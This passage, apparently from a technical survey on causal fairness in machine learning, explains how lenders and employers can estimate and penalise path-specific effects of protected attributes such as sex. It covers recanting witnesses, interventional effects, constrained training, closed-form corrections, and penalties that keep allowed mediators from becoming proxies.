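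5. Setting a person's attribute and mediator to the values they already have would leave the outcome unchanged (consistency).
6. Both groups occur at every value of C, and every mediator value found in one group also occurs in the other (positivity).

Cross-world independence is the most controversial of these because it concerns two values that nobody can observe for the same person, so no experiment can refute it. It also generally fails when the attribute influences a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, for example when sex influences occupation, which in turn influences both savings and repayment. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) offers another way to define the effects, by splitting the cause into components that act along different arrows. For a credit model, one component could be the sex recorded on the form, but it is harder to say what the others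 would be.

Measuring the effect on a model's score requires much weaker assumptions than measuring the effect on a label. The lender knows f, so if f uses only A, C and M, no hidden factor can link the mediator to the score. Cross-world independence then holds, since f(1, m, C) is a fixed number once C and m are known. The main remaining assumption is that sex and the mediator have no unmeasured common cause. But if one mediator is blocked and another allowed, the lender again needs a cross-world assumption, because it has to know how M(1) and W(0) occur together in the same people.

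### The recanting witness

Even with no hidden common causes, data may not determine the effect along a chosen path. Suppose occupation influences savings, and the bank treats two paths differently:

- sex → occupation → score (allowed)
- sex → occupation → savings → score (blocked)

To measure the blocked path, the bank has to combine a man's occupation as a man with the savings he would have in the occupation he would have held as a woman. Occupation takes one value where it influences savings and another where it influences the score. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their testimony.

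Suppose half the men and half the women have stable jobs. Of the people with stable jobs, 90% have high savings, and of the others, 10%. The model approves only applicants with both a stable job and high savings, so it approves 45% of each group. If everyone would have had the same kind of job had their sex been different, the effect along the blocked path is zero. But if everyone with a stable job would have had an unstable one, and everyone with an unstable job a stable one, men with stable jobs would get the savings that go with unstable jobs. The approval rate would then fall to 5%, and the effect would be −0.40. Both possibilities produce the same data, however many applicants the bank records.

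Pearl noted in 2001 that data cannot determine an effect of this shape, and left the general rule as an open problem. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl later solved it. According to their result, as given in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), a path-specific effect in a graph with no hidden variables and independent background factors is identified if and only if there is no recanting witness. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2017 work on lending, turn this into a simple check. They list the variables that the protected attribute points to directly, then put one mark on those whose arrow starts a blocked path and another on those whose arrow starts an allowed path. A variable with both marks is a recanting witness. The direct path has no intermediate variable, so its effect always passes the check.

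A mediator can lie on both a blocked and an allowed path without being a recanting witness. In the fire department's graph, gender influences strength both directly and through number of children. Suppose the department blocks every path through children and allows the path from gender straight to strength and then to hiring. Strength lies on both blocked and allowed paths, but the effect is still identified because gender's influence reaches strength through separate arrows. If the department instead blocks the path that runs from children directly to hiring but allows the one that runs from children through strength, number of children is a recanting witness. The department therefore has to treat both paths through children alike if it wants to determine the effect from data without further assumptions.

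The bank could likewise measure the combined effect of both paths through occupation. But Nabi and Shpitser warn that the effect along a larger set of paths is an upper limit on the blocked effect only under further assumptions, such as that all the paths push the outcome in the same direction. If they push in different directions, an allowed effect may offset a blocked one.

The bank may also be able to avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the separate effects are identified for a linear outcome in which the two mediators do not interact. A bank can't make repayment follow this form, but it can choose a score that adds points for occupation to points for savings. The approval rule in the example fails because it requires both a stable job and high savings.

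### Interventional effects

If the bank needs the interaction, it can estimate interventional effects instead of natural effects. Natural effects set each person's mediator to the value it would have had with a different attribute. Interventional effects draw the value at random from the mediator's distribution in the relevant group, as *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains. Nabi and Shpitser take this approach for attributes that nobody can manipulate.

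Write G(a) for a random draw from the distribution of M(a) among people with the same C. The interventional indirect effect is E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]. Suppose M is savings and L is occupation, which sex influences and which in turn influences both savings and the outcome. Miles gives a formula that amounts to

Σ_c P(c) Σ_m Σ_l E[Y | m, l, A=1, c] · P(l | A=1, c) · [P(m | A=1, c) − P(m | A=0, c)].

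It leaves women's occupations as they are and compares savings drawn from women with savings drawn from men.

This formula doesn't require cross-world independence, and it allows sex to influence occupation. It still requires consistency, positivity and no unmeasured common causes of sex and savings or of sex and the outcome. The analyst must also measure every common cause of savings and the outcome, including occupation. The direct and indirect parts no longer generally add up to the ordinary total effect.

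A more serious problem is that an interventional effect can be nonzero when no individual has a mediated effect. Suppose sex changes the savings of some people, but savings affect repayment only for others. Then sex doesn't change anyone's repayment through their savings. But random draws can assign people in the second group savings levels from the first, which can create an interventional effect. In Miles's counterexample, where the outcome is 0 or 1, this effect can come arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25.

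Miles quotes an earlier reply by VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who call such cases extremely unusual because they require two groups that don't overlap at all. That is a fair answer to the concern about a purely spurious effect, but partial separation between the groups could still distort the size of a real one. A bank that penalised the interventional effect might then change its model too much or too little.

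*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2022) proposes measures that avoid this problem. One of Díaz's examples is gender's influence on wages through field of study and work sector, where field of study can be a recanting witness. He replaces one of the two conflicting values of field of study with a random draw, which Le and colleagues call a "recanting twin". The resulting path effect is zero whenever the path carries no influence for anyone. The path effects add up to the total effect only with an extra term for the confounding by field of study.

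Recanting-twin effects can still differ greatly from natural effects. In the example with stable jobs and high savings, the recanting-twin effect along the blocked path is zero in both cases, while the natural effect is zero in one and −0.40 in the other. Le and colleagues compared the two kinds of effect in simulations with 320 settings, in which a path could help some people and harm others. Depending on the scenario, the effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and gave different rankings of the paths in 15% to 56%. The results depended heavily on how closely a person's value of the witness under one attribute matched their value under the other, which cannot be learned from any dataset. The two effects do have the same sign when a path affects everyone in the same direction. For binary outcomes, Le and colleagues also derive upper limits on the difference between the two effects.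 A bank can compute these limits from its data to check whether the recanting-twin effect is a good enough substitute before penalising it.

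## How is an average mediated effect penalised or constrained in training?

Once a bank can estimate the effect along its blocked paths, it can limit or penalise that effect while fitting the model, or fit the model as usual and correct the scores afterwards. The methods differ in what they change to bring the effect to zero, and some help the disadvantaged group less than a bank might expect.

In the earlier example of stable and unstable jobs, 70% of men (A = 0) and 40% of women (A = 1) have stable jobs. Men score 0.8 with a stable job and 0.4 without one, while women score 0.7 and 0.3. The direct effect is therefore −0.10, the mediated effect is −0.12 and the parity gap is −0.22. Assume now that half the applicants are men, that there are no background characteristics to consider, and that these scores are the true chances of repayment.

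### Limiting the effect while fitting the model

Nabi and Shpitser fit a statistical model of the whole dataset, including how the mediator depends on the attribute and how the outcome depends on both. Their objective is

maximise over α: L(D; α), subject to ε_l ≤ g(D; α) ≤ ε_u

where α stands for the model's parameters, L is the likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to the records D), g is the estimated effect along the blocked paths, and ε_l and ε_u are the bounds. The result describes what they call a "fair world". Of all the distributions in which the effect stays within the bounds, it is the one closest to the real distribution.

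In a linear model with only the direct path blocked, the effect is the coefficient on the attribute, so setting both bounds to zero is the same as dropping the attribute from the regression. Most other cases need general-purpose optimisation software.

A mediated effect that was removed in training can return when the lender scores new applicants. Suppose the lender blocks the job path. The mediated effect is the 0.4 that a stable job adds to a man's score, multiplied by the −0.3 difference between women's and men's shares of stable jobs. Training can bring this product to zero by setting the 0.4 to zero or by modelling both sexes as having the same share of stable jobs, whichever fits the records better. If it equalises the modelled shares, the scoring formula still adds 0.4 for a stable job. Real women are still less likely than men to have one, so the effect returns when the lender scores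 them.

Nabi and Shpitser therefore predict only from features whose distribution the constraint does not change, and average over the others using the fair world's probabilities. If 55% of both sexes had stable jobs in the fair world, every man would get a prediction of 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.62 and every woman 0.52, whatever their actual jobs. Chiappa and Gillam objected to this loss of individual information.

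How much information the lender loses depends on how it estimates the effect, because each estimator uses different parts of the model and the constraint alters only those parts. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* compares four estimators on simulated datasets of 5,000 records, limiting a direct effect of 2.19 to between −0.05 and 0.05. The unconstrained model had a mean squared error of 1.00.

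| Estimator | Models that the constraint alters | Features left for prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Mediator, outcome | Attribute, background | 3.46 |
| Inverse probability weighting | Attribute, mediator | Background | 5.01 |
| Weighted average of predictions | Attribute, outcome | Mediator, background | 2.80 |
| Triply robust | All three | Background | 4.87 |

The triply robust estimator gives the best protection against errors in measuring the effect, but it leaves only the background characteristics for prediction.

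Fitting can also be hard. For a flexible outcome model, Nabi and Shpitser use Bayesian additive regression trees, which draw many random sets of small decision trees, and they reject every draw that violates the bounds. In a simulation, they limited a direct effect with an odds ratio of 2.7 to between 0.7 and 2. Accuracy fell from 67.2% to 66.6%, compared with 61.2% when they dropped the attribute. But an odds ratio of 2 is still a large effect, and with tight bounds the program rejects so many draws that it becomes very slow. According to *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, general-purpose optimisers do not always find a good solution, because the likelihood can have many local peaks and the constraint is a complicated function of the parameters.

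### Building the constraint into the model

*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* avoids the complicated constraint by rewriting the outcome model so that the blocked effect becomes a single coefficient. Take the loan officers who gave 5 points for each 1,000 of savings and another 10 points for being a man. If the bank blocks both the direct path and the path through savings, it can write the model as

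E[Y | A, M] = w₀ + w_a · A + θ · (M − E[M | A])

where A is 1 for men, M is savings in thousands and θ is 5. The coefficient w_a is the whole blocked effect, 30 points. The bank sets it to zero and fits the rest with standard software. Applicants then gain or lose points only for savings above or below the average for their sex. A woman with 7,000, which is 2,000 above the women's average, gets the same score as a man with 11,000.

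The general version works for nonlinear models and several mediators:

E[Y | Z] = f(Z) − f̄(A) + w₀ + w_a · A

Here Z contains all the inputs, and f is a flexible function that equals zero when every input except the attribute is zero. To compute f̄(A), the analyst averages f over the mediators and background characteristics, using the person's actual attribute along the blocked paths and A = 0 along the allowed ones. Subtracting this average leaves w_a as the only term that carries the blocked effect.

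The result holds only if the direct path is also blocked, so a lender can't use it to remove the effect through the job path and keep the direct effect. The coefficient also equals the effect only if the mediator model is correct. For example, if the bank misestimates men's average savings by 1,000, a gap of 5 points remains.

Rewriting the model doesn't solve the problem of new applicants. In the simulation with the plug-in estimator, it also reduced the mean squared error only from 3.50 to 3.38. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* therefore also proposes fitting the model to past customers and current applicants together, treating the applicants' outcomes as missing data. This avoids averaging over the mediators, but the bank has to refit the model whenever new applicants arrive and must assume that, among people with the same features, those with missing outcomes would repay at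 the same rate as those with known outcomes.

This approach also changes how much each record counts. Instead of weighting all n records equally, the fit chooses a weight p_i for each one so that

Σ p_i = 1 and Σ p_i · m_i = 0

where m_i is the estimated effect for people with record i's background characteristics. In the same simulation, the reweighted fit had a mean squared error of only 1.17.

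Part of that improvement may not be real. Suppose the direct effect on a lender's scores is −0.20 for applicants under 40 and +0.10 for older ones, with equal numbers of each. The average effect is −0.05. If the fit gives older applicants two-thirds of the total weight, the weighted average is zero, but nobody's score has changed. In the simulated data, the effect varied strongly with background in this way, and the reported remaining effect of 0.02 is for the reweighted population. A bank that uses this method should recompute the effect with equal weights before relying on it.

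### Correcting the unconstrained predictor

Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, look for the best fair predictor among all functions of the inputs. Nabi and Benkeser apply this theory to path-specific effects. For squared error, the solution is the ordinary predictor plus a correction that the bank can compute from standard regressions.

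Let ψ(Z) be the score and ψ₀(Z) = E[Y | Z] the unconstrained predictor. The effect on the score is a weighted average of scores,

Θ(ψ) = E[κ(Z) · ψ(Z)],

in which the weights κ don't depend on ψ. If the bank blocks only the mediated effect, κ is zero for people with A = 1. For people with A = 0 it is

κ = [1 / P(A=0 | C)] · [P(M | A=1, C) / P(M | A=0, C) − 1].

For the lender, this is positive for men whose job status is more common among women and negative for men whose job status is less common among women. The solution follows in five steps:

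1. The expected squared error is E[(Y − ψ₀)²] + E[(ψ − ψ₀)²], and only the second term depends on ψ.
2. To impose Θ(ψ) = 0, add λ · Θ(ψ), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number chosen so that the minimum satisfies the constraint. The task for each combination of inputs z is then to minimise (ψ(z) − ψ₀(z))² + λ · κ(z) · ψ(z).
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives ψ(z) = ψ₀(z) − λ · κ(z) / 2.
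4. Putting this into the constraint gives Θ(ψ₀) − λ · E[κ²] / 2 = 0, so λ = 2 · Θ(ψ₀) / E[κ²].
5. The fair predictor is therefore ψ*(z) = ψ₀(z) − Θ(ψ₀) · κ(z) / E[κ²].

The mean squared error rises by Θ(ψ₀)² / E[κ²]. If the bank tolerates effects between −t and t, it leaves the predictor unchanged when the effect is in that range. Otherwise, it replaces Θ(ψ₀) in the correction with Θ(ψ₀) minus the nearer bound.

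In the lender's case, κ is −0.857 for men with stable jobs and 2 for men without, and E[κ²] is 0.857. The correction lowers the scores of men with stable jobs by 0.12 and raises other men's scores by 0.28, so all men get 0.68. The table shows the best predictors for three choices of blocked paths.

| Blocked paths | Man, stable job | Man, no stable job | Woman, stable job | Woman, no stable job | Parity gap |
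|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Direct only | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.32 | −0.14 |
| Job only | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Direct and job | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0 |

Blocking only the job path makes the mediated effect zero but leaves women's scores unchanged. Women still lose 0.4 for lacking a stable job, and the parity gap is the same as before. This will happen at any lender that uses this correction, because κ averages to zero among men with the same background, so the correction never changes either group's average score. The definition measures the mediated effect with men's scores, and the easiest way to remove it is to make those scores independent of men's jobs. If the effect were measured with women's scores instead, removing it would give every woman a score of 0.46 and leave men's scores unchanged, and the gap would still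 be −0.22.

When the lender also blocks the direct path, the gap closes. Men lose 0.11 and women gain 0.11, the same solution as setting w_a to zero in the rewritten model.

The correction is largest for people whose mediator values are rare in their own group and common in the other. When the lender blocks only the direct path, women with stable jobs gain 0.07 and other women gain 0.02. Nabi and Benkeser warn that the correction may fall mostly on some groups and barely change others. They compare the optimal correction with a simpler one, scoring everyone as if A were 0, which also removes the direct effect but generally increases the error more. For this lender, scoring women as men would raise the mean squared error by 0.005, compared with 0.002 for the optimal correction.

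With squared error, the correction can push a predicted probability below 0 or above 1. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, the same reasoning gives a quadratic equation for each person:

λκψ² − (1 + λκ)ψ + ψ₀ = 0

Exactly one solution lies between 0 and 1. There is no formula for λ in this case, so the bank tries a grid of values and keeps the one that brings the estimated effect closest to zero.

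The bank has to estimate ψ₀, κ and Θ. It should estimate Θ from the model's scores rather than from the recorded labels, because it needs to cancel the effect on the scores. If the outcome model is wrong, the effect on the scores differs from the effect on the labels, and a correction based on the labels removes the wrong amount. Nabi and Benkeser tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 records, deliberately leaving an interaction term out of the outcome model. In large samples, estimators based on the model's scores still brought the effect close to zero, but weighting the labels did not. No version reached the lowest possible error.

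The method also depends on good estimates of κ and needs each applicant's sex at the time of the decision. Nabi and colleagues point out that a predictor can become unfair when the mix of background characteristics changes, even if everything else stays the same, so the bank has to keep checking the effect after it starts using the model.

### Squared penalties in a neural network

Plečko and Bareinboim add the unfairness to the loss of a neural network. Their objective has the form

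minimise over f: average of L(Y, f) + λ · Σ_k (Θ_k(f) − τ_k)²

The sum covers the direct effect, the indirect effect and one spurious effect for each group. A group's spurious effect is the difference between its average score and the average score the whole population would have if everyone's attribute were set to that group's value. The target τ_k is zero for a blocked effect, and the attribute's effect on the recorded outcome for an allowed effect.

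The targets for allowed effects prevent the problem shown in the table above. Suppose the lender blocks the job path and keeps the direct effect at −0.10. Plečko and Bareinboim measure the indirect effect with the scores of the group coded 1, here women. With squared error and a very large λ, the best predictor gives every woman a score of 0.52, men with stable jobs 0.74 and other men 0.34. The parity gap shrinks to −0.10. Without the target for the direct effect, every woman would get 0.46, and the whole gap of −0.22 would become a direct effect.

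Men in this solution still gain 0.4 from a stable job, while women gain nothing. The constraints allow this because they apply only to averages measured from one side. The lender could prevent this difference by requiring a stable job to add the same amount to everyone's score. Jobs would then not affect the score, and all men would get 0.62 and all women 0.52.

A squared penalty never removes an effect completely. For a single blocked effect and squared error, repeating the derivation above with λ · Θ(ψ)² as the penalty gives

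Θ(ψ_λ) = Θ(ψ₀) / (1 + λ · E[κ²])

where ψ_λ is the best predictor for that λ. The lender's mediated effect of −0.12 shrinks only to −0.065 at λ = 1, and λ has to be about 13 to bring it to −0.01. The right λ therefore depends on the data and the loss, and there is no reason to expect a value from one dataset to work on another.

Plečko and Bareinboim choose λ by binary search:

1. Split the data into a training set and an evaluation set, and start with an interval from 0 to some large number.
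2. Train a network with λ at the midpoint of the interval.
3. On the evaluation set, test whether each effect equals its target.
4. If any test rejects, λ is too small, so continue with the upper half of the interval. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.
5. Stop when the interval is narrow enough, and return the last network.

Their networks are small, with two hidden layers of 16 units. They train each one for up to 500 passes through the data in batches of 512 records, and use five random starts.

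Step 3 of the search has a weakness, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true. If the standard error of an effect on the evaluation set is 0.02, a network with a true effect of 0.02 would pass a test at the 5% level about 83% of the time. A smaller evaluation set makes the test more lenient, so a bank with less data gets a smaller λ and a less fair model. It would be safer to require the whole confidence interval to lie within a tolerance the bank sets in advance.

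The last network may also have failed its test, since the search returns the final midpoint whatever the result. A bank should keep the passing network with the smallest λ. Random starting weights can cause a network to fail at a larger λ after another has passed at a smaller one, which a binary search doesn't allow for.

### Noise in small batches

Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of records. The average loss in a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in the whole training set, but the same is not true of a squared effect. If Θ̂ is an unbiased estimate of Θ from one batch, then

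E[Θ̂²] = Θ² + Var(Θ̂).

Suppose the true effect is 0.01 and the batch estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03. The true penalty is 0.0001, but the average penalty across batches is 0.0001 + 0.0009 = 0.001, ten times as large. Training then mostly reduces the variance, for example by making scores more alike for people with large weights, which lowers accuracy without making the model fairer. A larger λ worsens this distortion.

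Larger batches reduce the bias, since the variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. The bank can also remove the bias by estimating the effect on two independent batches and multiplying the results, because the expected value of Θ̂₁ · Θ̂₂ is Θ². The product is sometimes negative, but its gradient is correct on average.

We can also reduce noise by subtracting a constant b, such as the average recorded outcome, from every score before weighting it. The weights κ average to zero, so this doesn't change the expected effect.

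### A training loop

The following procedure combines squared penalties with the weights from the closed-form correction. It works for one mediator or a group of mediators that the bank treats alike, and it assumes the effects are identified.

1. **Split the records** into a training set, a tuning set and a test set. Choose a tolerance t, such as 0.01.
2. **Fit two classifiers** on the training set, one that predicts A from C and one that predicts A from C and M. For each record, compute

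   r = [P(A=1 | C, M) / P(A=0 | C, M)] · [P(A=0 | C) / P(A=1 | C)],

   which estimates how much more common the person's mediator value is in group 1 than in group 0.
3. **Compute the weights.** For the mediated effect, κ is (r − 1) / P(A=0 | C) if A = 0, and 0 if A = 1. For the direct effect, κ is −1 / P(A=0 | C) if A = 0, and 1 / (r · P(A=1 | C)) if A = 1. Cap extreme values, then keep the weights fixed.
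4. **Set the targets.** Use τ = 0 for a blocked effect and the training-set average of κ · Y for an allowed one.
5. **Train the model f** for a given λ. At each step, draw one batch for the loss and two separate batches for the penalty. On each penalty batch, compute u = average of κ · (f − b) − τ for every effect. Then take a gradient step on

   average loss + λ · Σ u₁ · u₂,

   where u₁ and u₂ come from the two penalty batches and the sum runs over the effects.
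6. **Repeat for several values of λ**, such as 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, with a few random starts each.
7. **Choose a model** on the tuning set. Estimate each effect with a confidence interval, discard every model with an interval that extends more than t from its target, and keep the most accurate of the rest.
8. **Check the chosen model once** on the test set. Measure the mediated effect with the scores of both groups, and report the parity gap as well.

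If no model passes step 7, λ may be too small, or the bank may have too few records to confirm that the effect is within the tolerance. If the problem is too few records, raising λ won't help, and the bank has to collect more data, use a more precise estimator or accept a wider tolerance.

A lender that is not allowed to use sex in its scoring formula can leave A out of the inputs to f. The direct effect on the score is then zero, so the lender penalises only the mediated effect.

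## How can a penalty keep allowed mediators from becoming proxies?

When a lender leaves sex out of a model's inputs, the model can still reproduce part of the direct effect of sex by using features that predict it, including mediators that the lender has chosen to allow. An allowed mediator's influence on the model's output then combines its own effect with part of the effect that the lender meant to remove.

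### How weight moves onto a mediator

In the savings example, loan officers gave 5 points for each 1,000 of savings and 10 points for being a man, and refitting without sex raised the 5 to 6. The extra point follows from a general rule for least squares. If the label is b · A + c · M plus noise, a model that uses only M gives it the weight

c + b · δ,

where δ is the slope in a regression of A on M. Here each extra 1,000 of savings raises the predicted chance that the applicant is a man by 0.1, so savings gain 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. With several features, each gains weight in proportion to its own weight in the best linear prediction of the attribute.

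A feature can gain weight in this way even if nobody used it before. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine clerks who set interest rates by salary and race and ignore zip codes. Zip code is correlated with race, but salary is not. If race is removed from the inputs, a model trained on the clerks' decisions charges lower rates in wealthy neighbourhoods, by an amount proportional to the correlation between zip code and race. Grabowicz and colleagues call this redlining, which none of the clerks practised, "induced discrimination".

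Penalising the parity gap creates the opposite problem. If savings are the only input, the gap is zero only when the model gives savings no weight. In a case study in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) found that a parity penalty sharply reduced the weight on a feature the decision-maker had good reason to use.

Such constraints can also turn an irrelevant feature into a proxy. Grabowicz and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on one feature, which was correlated with the attribute, but not on a second feature. Models trained under constraints such as equal approval rates relied more on the second feature as its correlation with the attribute grew. Using the second feature allowed them to use the first more while still meeting the constraint.

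### Averaging the attribute out

The simplest remedy is to include the attribute in training and average over it afterwards. The lender fits a full model f(a, x), then scores everyone with

Σ_a P(a) · f(a, x),

where P(a) is the share of each group among all applicants. In the savings example, the full model recovers the 5 points per 1,000 and the 10 points for being a man. Averaging gives every applicant 5 points in place of the 10 or 0.

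| Model | Points per 1,000 of savings | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 5 | 30 |
| Refitted without sex | 6 | 24 |
| Refitted without sex, zero parity gap | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted with sex, then averaged over sex | 5 | 20 |

Grabowicz and colleagues prove that this average preserves the combined influence of the other features. They measure that influence as the average change in the prediction when those features change and the attribute is random. In their simulations, dropping the attribute increased the influence of a correlated feature, while averaging kept it steady. The lender needs the attribute to train the model but not to score an applicant.

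Averaging preserves every influence in the full model, including unfair ones. If the clerks had deliberately used zip codes to turn away Black applicants, the averaged model would still reject applicants based on those zip codes. The method also requires data in which the attribute's influence can be separated from that of the other features, which is difficult when those features almost determine the attribute.

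### The Experian regulariser

Di Stefano and colleagues correct the shift during training, with a model that never takes the attribute as an input. They minimise (1 − λ) · L + λ · R, where L is the prediction loss and R is the penalty, so λ runs from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. **Estimate the propensity score.** This is b = P(A=1 | M), the probability that a person belongs to group 1 given all the mediators. It summarises the mediators in one number, because among people with the same b, the mediators have the same distribution in both groups.
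2. **Measure the direct effect in the labels.** Fit the regression Y ≈ α₀ + α₁ · b + β₀ · A. The coefficient β₀ compares people from different groups who have the same b, so it estimates the direct effect.
3. **Construct a "fair" target.** Subtract β₀/2 from the fitted values in group 1 and add β₀/2 in group 0. Both groups now follow the same line, with slope γ₁ = α₁.
4. **Fit a surrogate regression at each iteration.** Regress the model's current predictions on b and A to get a new slope α̃₁ and a new group difference β̃₀.
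5. **Penalise the surrogate's coefficients.** The penalty R is β̃₀², plus (α̃₁ − γ₁)² if α̃₁ is larger in absolute value than γ₁.
6. **Update the model.** The regression coefficients are smooth functions of the predictions, so gradient-based software can minimise the penalty together with the loss.

More flexible versions add powers of b and let the direct effect vary with b. Using the propensity score saves computing time, because every iteration would otherwise need a regression on all the mediators. The method works for gradient-boosted trees as well as logistic regression.

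The penalty on the slope keeps mediators from becoming proxies. The propensity score is the best estimate of group membership that the mediators allow. If predictions rise more steeply with b than the fair target does, the model is partly using the mediators to identify the group. In the savings example, the fair target rises by 5 points per 1,000 and the predictions of the model without sex rise by 6, so the penalty pulls the model's slope back towards 5.

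Penalising a single slope can correct every mediator's weight exactly in a linear model if the features have the same variances and correlations in both groups and the propensity score is also treated as linear. Dropping the attribute adds weight to the features in proportion to how they predict it, and reducing the slope with the least increase in prediction error removes weight in the same proportions.

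Di Stefano and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated records with ten features unrelated to the attribute, four mediators and two proxies. The mediators and proxies had the same relationship to the attribute, but only the mediators affected the outcome. As λ approached 1, the proxies' coefficients fell towards zero, while the mediators' coefficients approached those of the unrelated features, as in the equation that generated the data. A parity penalty produced very different coefficients. For large values of λ, the researchers found that training worked better when they started with a small λ and raised it slowly.

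This regulariser removes the direct effect and leaves mediated effects in place. The gap that remains in the fair target is the average of the two mediated effects, one measured from each group. For the lender whose model gives a stable job the same value for both sexes, the target shrinks the parity gap from −0.22 to −0.12, and the remaining −0.12 is the whole mediated effect.

The method also corrects the slope in one direction only. Suppose the officers had given the extra 10 points to women instead. Refitting without sex would then lower the value of savings from 5 points per 1,000 to 4. Because 4 is below the target slope, the penalty would do nothing, and part of the favour to women would remain. A bank could fix this by penalising any departure from γ₁.

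The estimates also need the usual assumptions of positivity and no unmeasured common causes. Positivity is hard to satisfy for a lender with hundreds of inputs. If the features together reveal most people's sex, few men and women have similar propensity scores, so the regression has little basis for comparing them. Di Stefano and colleagues further assume that the direct effect is roughly constant among people with the same score.

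### Penalties on derivatives

The Experian penalty controls the mediators together, while a penalty on derivatives can control each one separately. The derivative of a prediction with respect to a feature is how fast the prediction changes as that feature changes and the other inputs stay fixed. In a linear model it is the feature's weight, but in a neural network it can differ from person to person.

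Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, let an expert specify what some of these derivatives should be. Their penalty is the average over records of

max(0, Σ_j |∂f/∂x_j − g_j| − ε),

where g_j is the desired derivative for feature j and ε is a tolerance. The sum covers only the features for which the expert has given a value. Setting the protected attribute's g to zero removes its direct effect.

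They tested this on simulated data about grape yields, requiring no direct effect from potassium or polyphenols and a steadily decreasing effect from acid. The errors in the first two effects fell from 0.22 and 0.27 to zero, and accuracy fell only from 82.95% to 82.60%. But if a lender specifies a derivative for the protected attribute alone, the penalty doesn't stop weight from moving onto the mediators.

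Kancheti and colleagues' method can also penalise the total derivative, which includes changes that pass through mediators. This doesn't protect allowed mediators either, because the total derivative, like the parity gap, does not separate allowed paths from blocked ones.

Edström and colleagues add a second penalty for the allowed paths. They first fit an unconstrained network f_U to all the direct causes of the outcome, including the protected attribute. They then copy the network and adjust the copy f to minimise the average of

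L(f, f_U) + λ_N · Σ |∂f/∂n| + λ_P · Σ |∂f/∂p − ∂f_U/∂p|.

The first sum runs over inputs n whose arrows into the prediction are blocked, and it pushes their derivatives towards zero. The second runs over inputs p whose arrows are allowed, and it holds their derivatives at their original values. The loss L compares the new predictions with those of f_U instead of the recorded labels, which reduces overfitting. The network needs a smooth activation function because training requires derivatives of derivatives.

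The final network still takes the attribute as an input, although the attribute should hardly affect its output. A lender that is not allowed to enter an applicant's sex could set that input to the same value for everyone.

*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) also holds effects at estimated values. It penalises the difference between each attribute's effect on the prediction and its estimated causal effect on the label, to stop classifiers from relying on accidental correlations. If sex affected past loan decisions, the method would preserve that effect, so a lender who wanted to remove it would have to replace the estimate with zero.

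### When both penalties can reach zero

A model cannot always remove a blocked influence and keep an allowed one unchanged. Edström and colleagues prove that, for a blocked direct path from A and an allowed arrow from M, a predictor that does both exists if and only if

∂²E[Y | A, M, C] / ∂M ∂A = 0,

where C stands for the other direct causes of the outcome. This cross-derivative is zero when the effect of M on the expected outcome is the same at every value of A.

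The condition is necessary because if such a predictor exists, it does not depend on A, so its slope in M cannot depend on A. That slope must equal the expected outcome's slope in M, which therefore cannot depend on A.

The condition is also sufficient. If the slope in M never depends on A, the expected outcome is the sum of one part that depends on M and C and another that depends on A and C. Fixing A at any constant in the second part gives a function that does not depend on A and has the same slope in M.

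For a binary attribute, effects are measured as differences instead of derivatives. If a stable job adds 0.4 to the probability of repayment for both men and women, the lender can preserve that effect in a model that ignores sex. If it adds 0.4 for men and 0.3 for women, no single value matches both, and the lender must compromise. With several allowed features, the condition must hold for each one.

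Whether the condition holds also depends on the scale. A logistic regression without interactions satisfies it for log-odds but generally not for probabilities. Edström and colleagues applied their penalties to log-odds when predicting reoffending.

### Testing the two penalties

Edström and colleagues simulated one process that satisfies the condition and one that does not. In both, A and C share a hidden common cause, and M equals A plus noise. The outcome is −A + C + M plus noise in the additive process and A · C · M plus noise in the multiplicative one. Only the direct path from A is blocked. They ran 500 replicates of each process at each of six noise levels, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test cases per replicate.

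In the additive process, a heavy penalty on only the blocked path raised the derivative for A from −1 to 0, as intended. But the derivatives for M and C each fell from about 1 to about 0.5, so about half of A's negative influence moved to each. This happened to C even though A does not affect it, because A and C are correlated.

Exact least squares on the same equations gives a less even split, with a shift of 0.6 for M and 0.2 for C. The reason for the difference is unclear, but weight moves onto the two allowed features in both calculations.

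With both penalties, larger weights reduced the errors on the blocked and allowed paths in the additive process. In the multiplicative process, they reduced only the error on the blocked path. Edström and colleagues also tried fixing A at its average, which is similar to averaging the attribute out. This worked well in the additive process but predicted poorly in the multiplicative one, because the average of A is zero there, which makes the product A · C · M zero for everyone.

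The second penalty depends on the accuracy of the unconstrained network. If that network wrongly attributes some of A's influence to M, the penalty preserves the error.

### Blocking a mediator as well

A lender may want to allow some mediators and block others. The easiest way to block a mediator is to drive the derivative of the prediction with respect to that mediator to zero, but this discards the mediator completely. It may also change the effect of an allowed feature. Suppose savings (M) are blocked, years in work (C) are allowed, and the two interact, so that savings matter more for people with longer careers. If the model drops savings, it can't keep the original effect of years in work.

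Edström and colleagues solve this by removing the attribute's influence one step earlier, from savings themselves:

1. Train a model that predicts savings from sex and years in work, with the arrow from sex blocked and the arrow from years in work allowed.
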